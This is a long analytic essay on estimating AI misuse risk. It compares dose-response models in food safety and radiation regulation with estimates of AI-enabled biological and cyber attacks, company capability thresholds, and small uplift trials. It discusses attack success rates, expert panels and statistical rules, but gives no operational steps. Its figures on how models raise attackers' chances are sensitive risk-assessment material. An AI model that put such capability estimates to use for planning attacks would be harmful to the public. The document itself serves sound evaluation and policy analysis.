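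The main estimate sets the benefit to defenders at zero, even though they would have the AI model too, so wider availability always raises the estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues test this assumption by cancelling part of the harm from the two least skilled tiers of attackers, which cause about 73% of the total. Cancelling a quarter of that harm lowers the public API figure from $67.9 billion to $55.5 billion, and cancelling three quarters lowers it to $30.7 billion. Cancelling all of it would leave about $18 billion, assuming defenders gain nothing against more skilled attackers.

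### From exposure to harm in Righetti's model

Righetti's model of biological attacks covers the whole path from exposure to harm. It deals with lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and with epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. Groups of people with different training play the part of the hosts, and their chance of technical success is the response. The model multiplies six parameters:

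- **A** is the number of people in a group who could afford the equipment.
- **L** is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- **O** is the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection.
- **R** is the share of capable people who would try in a given year.
- **E** is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.
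- **D** is the number of deaths if it does.

The next table shows the main values. Arrows mark the values that change in the AI scenario. E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for every group, with or without AI.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

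The evidence is strongest for A, which Righetti estimated from American records of degrees and wealth and then scaled to the world. It is much weaker for R, because so few people have ever tried such an attack that he drew on comparisons such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. His estimate of R for biology PhDs ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million.

L is itself an average over a dose-response curve, in which the dose is months of effort. Of attackers who put in at least one month, Righetti expects 32% to last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. He uses a survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters, whose median answers gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Averaging those chances over how long attackers persist gives about 1%, and most of the successes come from the few who continue for a year or more.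 A food safety assessor does the same calculation when averaging a dose-response curve over the different amounts of bacteria that people swallow.

The report defines O inconsistently. In the summary tables, Righetti labels it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but in the text he defines it as the operational success rate. In a more detailed table, he applies a rate of 65% to the 33,000 PhDs who succeed in the laboratory and gets 22,000 who could carry out the whole attack. O is therefore the share who get through, and the label in the summary tables is reversed.

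The main result supports this reading. Without AI, the number of capable PhDs is 150,000 × 20% × 67%, or about 20,000. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, there are 0.006 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.12%. The same method applies to the other groups.

| Group | Capable people without AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Capable people with AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
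|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 0.12% | 40,000 | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.03% | 572,000 | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 52,000 | 0.01% | 520,000 | 0.21% |
| Total | 124,000 | 0.16% | 1,132,000 | 1.1% |

Righetti's published results are 0.15% without AI and 1.05% with it, and the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the model gave broadly similar medians. If O were the share stopped, the same arithmetic would give 0.18% without AI, which is still close to the published result, but about 2.7% with AI.

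The totals differ from the published figures, partly because of rounding. For example, L for people without a science degree is 0.05% in the detailed estimates and 0.1% in the summary. This helps explain why the table above has 124,000 capable people without AI, while Righetti reports 89,000.

The other reason is that each parameter in the full model is a range of possible values. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies them, adds up the groups and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figure is the median of the results, and the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose two independent quantities each have a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 100. The median of each is 1, but the median of their sum is 101, because at least one of them is 100 in 64% of cases. Righetti's intermediate results show a similar gap. The yearly chance of an attack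 is 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups, which adds up to 0.5%, but it is about 1% for all of them together.

The gap is larger for deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, while the headline figure is 2,000. The range for D is 100,000 to 10 million, and 2.5 million appears to be its average, which a few very deadly epidemics raise well above the median. Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected" deaths, but strictly an expectation is the average of all the simulated results, which would be higher than the median.

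### How AI changes the number of people who try

In Righetti's AI scenario, science graduates gain ten points in a three-month laboratory trial, and a panel of judges rates the attack plans they draw up with AI as satisfactory. He adds the full ten points to L for science graduates, doubles L for biology PhDs and raises it tenfold for everyone else. The trial result translates only loosely into L. If only 32% of attackers last three months, a ten-point gain among participants who stay to the end would add only about three points to L, unless people who persist for longer gain more.

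O stays the same even though AI helps with planning. The few novices who can do the laboratory work without AI are probably unusually able, and would cope better than most with the other obstacles too. With AI, people of more ordinary ability also get through the laboratory stage, and Righetti assumes that their lower ability roughly cancels out the help with planning.

R doubles for science graduates and for people without a science degree, because people who know that AI improves their chances may be more willing to try. The dose therefore changes the exposure, unlike in the salad example, where adding bacteria does not increase the number of people who eat the salad.

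With the rounded values, raising L alone increases the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.69%, and raising R alone increases it only to 0.20%. Raising both increases it to 1.1%, because the extra attempts come from groups that have also become more capable. An estimator who measured success in a trial and assumed that the number of people who try stays fixed would miss nearly half of the increase. Righetti finds a stronger interaction when he varies the parameters for science graduates further. Raising only L, to 10%, leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only R, to one per million, leaves it below 33,000, but making both changes raises it above 100,000.

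AI also changes who causes the risk. Without AI, biology PhDs are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the risk, much as a vulnerable minority accounts for most of the risk from a single Salmonella cell. With AI, science graduates account for about 60% of the risk. By Righetti's figures, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try.

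Anterola and colleagues raise a similar issue for cybercrime. They assume AI adds a fixed percentage to the number of attacks. But an attacker whose AI agents work without supervision could launch far more attacks than a person could by hand. The number of attacks would then depend more on capability than on the number of attackers.

Capability can also affect the severity of an attack. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps identify viruses that would spread. E then rises to 30% and D to 10 million, which brings the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.3% and the headline figure for deaths to 52,000.

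None of these scenarios includes safeguards, so in effect everyone has access to the AI. The model could represent a release condition as the share of people with access. Suppose a tenth of each group had access, and would-be attackers were no more likely than others to have it. The yearly chance of an epidemic would then be the baseline of 0.16% plus a tenth of the increase, or about 0.26%. Would-be attackers would probably seek access more actively than other people, so the true figure would be higher.

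### Matching the terms

The table below matches each food safety term with its nearest AI counterpart. The weakest matches involve people, because a would-be attacker chooses to use the model and then harms somebody else.

| Food safety term | AI counterpart | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Virulence of a strain | Capability of the model | Fair. Both affect how much a given dose can do, but capability has several dimensions and usually no natural unit. |
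| Dose | Amount of use, in tokens, money or hours | Good for agents that work alone. Weak for people, who differ in how well they use a model. |
| ID50 | Computing budget at which a model succeeds half the time | Fair. It depends on the target as well as the model. |
| Exposure | Release conditions and the number of people who try | Weak. AI can itself raise the number who try. |
| Host | Would-be attacker | Weak. In food safety the host is also the victim. |
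| Susceptibility of the host | Training and persistence | Fair. In both cases a small minority can account for most of the risk. |
| Infection | Success at the technical work | Fair. Both are intermediate endpoints, and harm does not always follow. |
| Illness | An attack that causes harm | Weak. Illness affects one person for each host, while one attack can affect millions. |
| Severity of illness | Harm per successful attack | Good, although AI may change it. |
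| Dose-response curve | Chance of success at each level of use | Weak. The data cover few levels of use, and no established theory gives the shape. |

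## Is there a level of AI capability below which it adds no risk?

Many AI companies require extra safeguards only once a model reaches a stated level of ability, which they call a capability threshold. A model below that threshold may still add risk, because the only models that add none are probably those so weak that they give people nothing they couldn't get as easily elsewhere. As models improve beyond that point, risk can start very small and then grow quickly, which in a small trial looks like a threshold. Microbiologists also once believed that some doses of a pathogen were too small to cause infection, but they later abandoned the idea.

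### Why infections have no safe dose and some toxins may

The older idea was the minimal infective dose, an amount of a microbe below which nobody becomes infected and above which everybody does. FAO and WHO now consider such models invalid. In a single-hit model, each cell has some chance of starting an infection on its own, so no dose above zero is completely safe. The agencies advise scientists against using the phrase "minimal infective dose", and they warn that people often misread the ID50, the dose that infects half of those exposed, as a threshold.

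Some bacteria, such as Staphylococcus aureus, release a toxin into food left in a warm kitchen, and the toxin causes illness even if the bacteria are dead by the time someone eats the food. A single infecting microbe may get past the body's barriers by luck and multiply, but a toxin can't multiply, and a very small amount of it has no effect on anyone. FAO and WHO therefore accept that a minimal toxic dose may exist. This dose can differ from person to person, so a dose is safe for a whole population only if it is below the threshold of the most sensitive member.

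FAO and WHO classify agents by how they cause harm, which does not always separate living agents from non-living ones. They group cancer-causing chemicals with microbes because any dose carries some probability of cancer. They also treat bacteria that make their toxin inside the gut as infections, since those bacteria must first survive and settle there.

### Bacteria that help each other

Single-hit models also assume that each microbe's chance of causing infection does not depend on how many others are present. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* (Cornforth, Matthews et al., 2015) tested this assumption using diamondback moth larvae and *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that infects insects. Each bacterium carries a toxin crystal that makes holes in the insect's gut wall. Any bacterium in the gut can invade through those holes, so each one benefits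 from the others' toxin.

To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the larvae spores of a strain that makes no toxin and added measured amounts of toxin from another source. With the toxin held constant, a thousandfold increase in spores raised mortality by only about 20%. They then gave each larva 900 spores and varied the toxin, using 48 larvae at each dose. At small doses, mortality was lower than the exponential model predicts, and it then rose more steeply. The exponential model is the steepest of the standard single-hit curves, so none of the others could fit the results either.

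Cornforth and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-like", meaning that at low doses each extra unit adds more risk than the one before. They do not claim that there is a dose below which no larva can die.

In two further experiments, with 2,073 larvae and normal toxin-carrying bacteria, the researchers measured how far the pattern would mislead a risk assessor. They set aside the low-dose results, fitted the standard models to the doses that had killed more than 20% of the larvae, and extended the best curve to lower doses. At the highest dose they had set aside, the curve overestimated mortality by 87% in one experiment and by 161% in the other. In the latter experiment, the curve predicted about 25% mortality at an average dose of 131 spores, but only about 10% of the larvae died.

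The error varied with dose. Cornforth and colleagues resampled the data from the first experiment 5,000 times, and at three of the low doses the curve was too high in 89% to 98% of the samples. At three other low doses it was more often too low, though not by a statistically significant amount. Cooperation could also make the standard models underestimate the risk from small doses, if the first few units of toxin did most of the damage and later ones added little.

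The experiment tested one bacterium in one inbred insect population. The researchers expect similar errors for human diseases in which bacteria release toxins freely, such as cholera, but they did not test any. In their 2021 guidance, FAO and WHO still rely on single-hit models, although they ask assessors to consider whether microbes might act together.

### Radiation and the choice of a default

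Radiation regulators have even less evidence at low doses. High doses damage DNA and cause cancer, but below a few hundred millirem (a unit of radiation dose), it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Since the 1950s, American and international rules have relied on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer falls in proportion to the dose, down to zero.

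An invented example shows how much the predicted harm depends on this assumption. If a dose of 10,000 units gives 1% of people cancer, the linear model predicts that a dose of 100 units will give cancer to one person in 10,000. When 100 million people each receive 100 units, it predicts 10,000 cases, while a model with a threshold at 200 units predicts none. Those 10,000 cases would be very hard to pick out among cancers with other causes.

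American rules set maximum radiation doses and also require nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. The second requirement makes sense if every dose carries some risk, but if doses below the limit were harmless, money spent on reducing them further would be wasted.

In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider both the model and ALARA, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order called both scientifically unsound, but according to Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, it cited no evidence and was not a response to new data on human health. The NRC then proposed to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts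 nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). Facilities would have to take stricter measures only as doses approached the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard, and the commission maintains its limits are well below the doses associated with health effects. The NRC was still preparing the change in late August, according to Brumfiel's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

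According to Bogen, the government's priorities changed without any change in the evidence. A default assumption about low doses is partly a decision about which mistake is worse. Regulators may waste money controlling harmless doses if they assume a linear model, or fail to prevent real cancers if they assume a threshold. Congress made such a decision for food in 1958 with the Delaney Clause, which banned any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The Food and Drug Administration used the clause to ban artificial sweeteners because of studies in rats, and critics objected that the rats had received unrealistic amounts.

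### A five-step attack chain

People who estimate AI misuse also need a default curve. An attack that requires a chain of steps gives a very different shape from the straight line they might naturally choose. If an attack has five steps, each with the same chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the chance per step raised to the fifth power. The table shows how the overall chance grows as a more capable model raises the chance per step, and what a trial with 50 participants would probably find.

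| Chance per step | Chance of completing all five | Expected successes among 50 people | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 16 | practically zero |

This curve has no threshold. Any increase in the chance of success at each step raises the overall chance of success, even at the low end of the curve. But a researcher who ran the trial with four successively better models would probably see no successes with the first, none or one with the second, a few with the third and many with the fourth. The researcher could easily, and mistakenly, conclude that the first two models were harmless.

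Doubling the chance per step multiplies the risk by 32 here, whereas doubling a low dose on a single-hit curve only doubles the risk. A straight line from zero to the bottom row of the table would predict that 8% of people succeed when the chance per step is 0.2, which is 256 times too high. In this example a linear default errs on the side of caution, as the standard models mostly did for the moth larvae. The cause is also similar. Toxin and spores together killed more larvae than their separate effects would suggest, and help with one step of an attack is worth more when the other steps are also likely to succeed.

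The simulated network attack from the previous section may be a real case of such a curve. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16. Neither finished the attack, whereas GPT-5.5 finished it 20% of the time and Mythos Preview 60%. Anterola and colleagues interpret the first completions as a genuine change of regime, but a smooth curve could produce the same results. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a success rate of 87% per step would give about a 1% chance of finishing, 95% would give 19%, and 98.4% would give 60%. The real steps are not equally hard, but the example shows how a modest gain in per-step reliability can turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works.

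The curve for a real attack can also bend less sharply than the one in the five-step example. If AI helps with only one step and the others stay at 0.2, the curve is a straight line, so raising that step from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the overall chance of success, from 0.03% to 0.06%. Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If an intruder can enter a network either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw, and each method works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 36%. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack have more than one route, so a model that allows only one would underestimate the chance of success.

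The added risk can still be exactly zero. If a person cannot complete a necessary step even with the model's help, help with the other steps does not raise that person's chance of success. Uplift is also measured against other available tools, so someone with a search engine gains nothing from a model that is worse at every step. Food safety has no close parallel, since the bacteria in a salad are no less harmful when the chicken contains more of them. However, even a weak model might save an attacker time or give someone the confidence to try.

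### Sharp thresholds that differ from person to person

The five-step curve is smooth but can look like a threshold, and a population of people with different thresholds can also produce a smooth curve. Suppose each would-be attacker always fails below a certain level of AI capability and always succeeds above it. Suppose also that, on a capability scale from 0 to 100, the levels people need follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15.

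At a capability of 50, half of these people can succeed, compared with 16% at 35, about 2% at 20, and about 0.1% at 5. Under the toxicologists' tolerance assumption, applied here to attackers, the curve for the population rises smoothly even though each person's own curve is a single jump.

In a population of a million, about 1,350 people could already succeed with an AI at capability 5, and an improvement from 5 to 6 would add roughly 330 more. A safe capability level would have to be below what the person who needs the least help requires, just as a safe dose of a toxin has to be below the threshold of the most sensitive person. A trial is unlikely to include that person, since a random group of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including anyone from the 0.1% of the population who need the least help.

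The shape of a population curve therefore can't show whether individuals have thresholds, or whether someone who has failed with a given AI model would gain by trying again.

### Whether it matters who gets the help

The shape of the curve also determines whether a given amount of assistance is more dangerous when a few people receive it or when many do. FAO and WHO illustrate the point with Listeria, a bacterium that rarely infects healthy people but can kill vulnerable ones, and norovirus. In their model of Listeria, each cell has a chance of about one in a trillion of making a susceptible person ill. A meal with a billion cells then carries a risk of about 0.1%. If the same billion cells were spread over 100 meals, each meal would carry about a hundredth of that risk, and the expected number of illnesses would be the same. (Newer data suggest that Listeria is more infectious than this,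 but the result holds as long as the risk per meal stays small.)

Norovirus is so infectious that the number of people infected depends heavily on how the viruses are distributed among servings. Its ID50, the dose that infects half the people who consume it, is 18 viruses, so a single serving with 1,800 viruses will almost certainly infect the one person who eats it. If the same viruses were divided equally among 100 servings, each would contain 18, and about 50 people would become infected. One person can be infected only once, so most of the viruses in the single serving cause no additional infections.

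The curve for the five-step attack bends the other way, so help concentrated on a few people is more dangerous than the same help spread across many. Suppose 300 people each start with a 0.2 chance of completing each step. If AI raises everyone's chance to 0.4, about three complete the attack. If the same total improvement goes to only 100 people and raises their chance to 0.8, about 33 do. If AI helped with only one step, the curve would be straight and the two cases would give the same result.

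The effect of a model also depends on how skilled the person already is. Raising the chance per step from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 16 points. A study that tests only novices could therefore find almost no effect from a model that considerably helps people with some training. A model may improve a novice's chances at each step by more than an expert's, which would offset part of this difference.

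On a curve like this, limiting how much help each person can get reduces risk more than proportionally. Cutting the chance of success per step from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the overall chance of success from 33% to 1%. But the curve must eventually flatten, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Once a group of attackers is nearly certain to succeed, giving them more help adds little risk, and the greater danger is that others get the same help, as with norovirus. FAO and WHO add that the largest doses often determine the risk to a population, so assessors need to know how doses vary as well as their average. For AI, they would need to know how much help the heaviest users get, which an average over all users would hide.

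### Capability thresholds in company policies

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds that three companies had published. The table paraphrases them and gives the date of each document.

| Company and document | Threshold for biological weapons | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds; a higher level covers help to more expert teams | None |
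| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021; a higher level covers novel threats | Removal of existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks; a higher level covers attacks on well-defended targets without human help |

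These thresholds do not repeat the mistake of the minimal infective dose, because the companies do not claim that a model below them is harmless. They refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help and to harm on a "severe scale", which leaves room for smaller effects. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a capability threshold as a trigger for additional safety measures and note that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they release a model.

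This reply is correct about what the thresholds mean, but it leaves open how much risk is acceptable below them. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk they will accept, then use that figure to help choose the capability level at which safeguards begin. Other industries publish such figures. American aircraft should have no more than a one in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with comparably clear limits in 2024, and Anterola and colleagues still found limited justification for the companies' thresholds two years later. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable,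 Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform decisions but not to determine them. They also warn that a strict risk limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

Small accepted risks can add up. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company whose new system adds 0.01% to the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If ten companies each released such a system and the effects were additive, the risk would rise by 0.1%, even though every company had stayed below its own threshold. Radiation rules have addressed this problem by pairing a dose limit with the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), so that operators keep reducing doses that are already legal. An AI company could do the same by requiring cheap safeguards for models below the threshold and stronger safeguards for those above it.

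The wording of the thresholds is a more immediate weakness. Anthropic has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower biological threshold, and that on a literal reading many existing models would pass the higher one, so it expects to revise the text. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its biological threshold without definitive evidence that the model had done so. Acting before the evidence is conclusive is sensible when risk rises gradually, because no test result will show exactly when a model becomes dangerous.

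The companies' thresholds also differ. In April 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached its cyber threshold, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the simulated network attack more often than GPT-5.5 in the same test and, according to Anterola and colleagues, met OpenAI's definition. But it triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

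### A proposed floor for cyber capability

Anterola and colleagues propose removing such differences with a minimum standard for all companies. Its lowest level uses the 32-step network attack. Testers would set a computing budget of 100 million tokens and fix the software around the model and the number of attempts before they begin. The company would have to add safeguards if the model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Higher levels would cover finding software flaws independently and carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets.

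To avoid basing the decision on a single noisy result, Anterola and colleagues use a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate which true success rates are compatible with a given number of successes. For two successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Under their rule, a model triggers safeguards when the lower end of the interval is above zero.

The rule does not achieve its purpose, because the interval's lower bound is above zero exactly when the model has succeeded at least once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of 0.25%, and one in a thousand gives 0.0025%. A model with a true success rate of zero would never complete the attack, even by luck, so a single success rules out a rate of exactly zero.

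Whether a model triggers the rule then depends heavily on the number of attempts. The formula is the same one used to calculate the chance of infection from several microbes.

| True chance of completing the attack | Chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts | Chance of triggering the rule in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | practically certain |

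A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt could trigger the rule through one lucky run, while one with a 20% chance would fail to trigger it in ten attempts about one time in nine. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents a company from stopping when the results suit it. But unless all companies use the same number, a company that plans ten attempts faces a lower standard than one that plans a hundred.

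An early report on Mythos Preview gave three completions in ten attempts, and a later one gave six in ten. Both results would trigger the rule, but ten attempts leave a model's true ability very uncertain. The confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the first result and from about 26% to 88% for the second.

To guard against a lucky run, a rule would have to require the lower end to exceed some positive number. With a limit of 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would qualify on either result, but GPT-5.5, with two successes, would not. Anterola and colleagues avoid such a limit because someone would have to defend the number. The limit would also miss more of the dangerous models. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach three successes in ten attempts only about a third of the time.

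For a safety rule, clearing a dangerous model is probably the more serious error, so acting on a single success is a reasonable precaution even without a confidence interval, provided testers check that the success was real. The interval would be more useful for deciding when a company may go without safeguards. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. If the standard required the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, a company would have to show 72 failures in a row, and one that ran too few attempts would have to keep its safeguards.

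## What can small trials show about a rare outcome?

A trial with about 150 people can show that AI does not raise the success rate at a hard task by ten percentage points, but it usually can't show whether AI has doubled a very low success rate. Microbiologists faced the same difficulty when they fed bacteria to people, and they partly avoided it by choosing doses large enough to infect many of the volunteers.

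### Feeding trials

In a feeding trial, researchers give healthy volunteers a measured number of microbes and record who becomes infected or ill. FAO says that money, ethics and logistics keep the groups small, so researchers work at doses where many people respond. Three of the groups in the cholera experiments described earlier had 4, 13 and 23 members.

The curve that FAO and WHO use for Campylobacter shows why nobody runs such trials at low doses. At an average dose of one bacterium, it gives a 0.35% chance of infection. A researcher who gave that dose to 20 volunteers would see no infections 93% of the time, and would need about 860 volunteers to expect three. At an average dose of about 1,600 bacteria, about ten of the 20 would become infected. Researchers then use the single-hit model to estimate the risk at small doses from the results at large ones. No trial can check the lowest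 part of the curve directly. FAO points out that an experiment can't even establish whether a threshold exists, because it will always miss a small enough response.

The result also depends on the endpoint, the outcome that the researchers count. In the Campylobacter trials, 29 of the 89 infected volunteers fell ill. The dose that infects half of people is about 1,600 bacteria, but no dose makes half of people ill, because the chance of illness levels off at 33% however many bacteria a person swallows.

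That fraction is uncertain. With 89 people, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 43%. The fraction may also change with the dose. FAO reports that illness among infected volunteers became more common at higher doses in some experiments and less common in others, and that the numbers were often too small to show a trend. Assessors treat the fraction as constant because they have no better alternative. The count of ill people also depends on how a study defines illness, since studies use different lists of symptoms and only some require a laboratory test.

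People who run AI trials also have to choose an endpoint, and the word "uplift" does not identify which one they chose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity the study estimates.

### Company trials and the rule of three

AI companies' trials in 2026 were about as small as feeding trials. In June, Anthropic described two in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one, ten chemists with PhDs worked alone on plans for a novel chemical weapon, seven with the model and three with only the internet. In the other, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user. Outside experts graded the written plans,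 and nobody did laboratory work.

Anthropic reports significant uplift for the chemists who had the model. The biology teams said the model helped them moderately or a great deal with most steps, but each of their plans had a critical gap.

Five failures out of five are weak evidence that success is rare. If n independent attempts each have a true chance of success p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If nobody in a group of n succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3/n. The table uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for very small groups.

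| Result | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| No sound plan from 5 teams (Mythos 5, June 2026) | 45% |
| No sound plan from 10 biologists (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 26% |
| No complete protocol from 12 biologists (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 22% |
| No success among 100 people | 3.0% |
| No success among 3,000 people | 0.1% |

(The interval in the previous section gave 31% for ten failures in a row because it allows for error in both directions.)

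Control groups have the same weakness. If three people with only internet access all failed, their true success rate could still be as high as 63%. A comparison with so few controls can detect a very large effect but can't measure the baseline.

The two April trials come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the protocol trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write instructions for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than six people with only the internet. If the graders had only marked each protocol pass or fail, every participant would have failed and the trial would have shown no difference between the groups.

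Counting failures makes a small trial more sensitive but does not remove the noise. Ten people who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while users of the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. The newer model may not have been worse, since chance or a difference in conditions could explain the gap. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later group had three days.

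Two similar exercises gave different results within a few months. In the June exercise, Anthropic asked six teams to design a defence against a crop disease using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general biologists outscored all three teams with specialists, and the company took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. In September, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. If six equally good teams finished in random order, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Both exercises are therefore consistent with no difference between the two kinds of team, but also with a modest advantage for specialists. Neither exercise could measure uplift directly, because every team had the model. For the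 June exercise, graders instead estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

Small panels can also make a company's conclusion depend on one or two people. In an outside review, MCNAIR objected that the risk finding for Mythos 5.1 may depend on fewer than ten experts, of whom only three assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0. The median rating is 3 and the average is 2.

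Earlier company trials were similar. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial from that year in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. OpenAI's larger 2024 trial, with 50 biologists and 50 students, found small, statistically insignificant gains in the accuracy of their answers. Both trials tested models that the companies have long since replaced.

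### The Active Site trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was larger than any of these. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025, with 77 novices in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. Most were undergraduates. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Both groups were taught only safety rules and, for four hours, how to use AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

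The main endpoint was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

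The few successes were concentrated in the same people. The published differences and ratios imply that about 18% of the internet group succeeded at the second task in the sequence and 12% at the third. If these successes were independent, only about 2% would have succeeded at both, yet 6.6% completed the whole sequence. Multiplying these two rates by the 55% success rate on the first task gives about 1.2%, less than a fifth of the actual completion rate. Researchers could easily make this mistake if they gave each task to different people, because they couldn't see how people who completed one task did at the next.

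#### Pooling the tasks

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, the three in the core sequence and two others. Their statistical model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are somewhat similar, so each task's result helps to estimate the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, it gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

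This is better evidence of a modest benefit than the main result, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, and the estimate for the core sequence now depends partly on tasks outside it. The ratio is also for one typical task, and the ratio for a chain of tasks could be larger. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three successive tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9.

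#### Progress through the steps

The AI group did better on most measures of partial progress. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The AI group also succeeded at the first task, a routine one, about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

These results are not independent, because a person who reaches the fourth step of a task has also completed the first three. A group that starts well will therefore tend to lead at every later step. Speed could also be a misleading measure of success. In the second task, people with AI sent in their first order for materials sooner, but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else.

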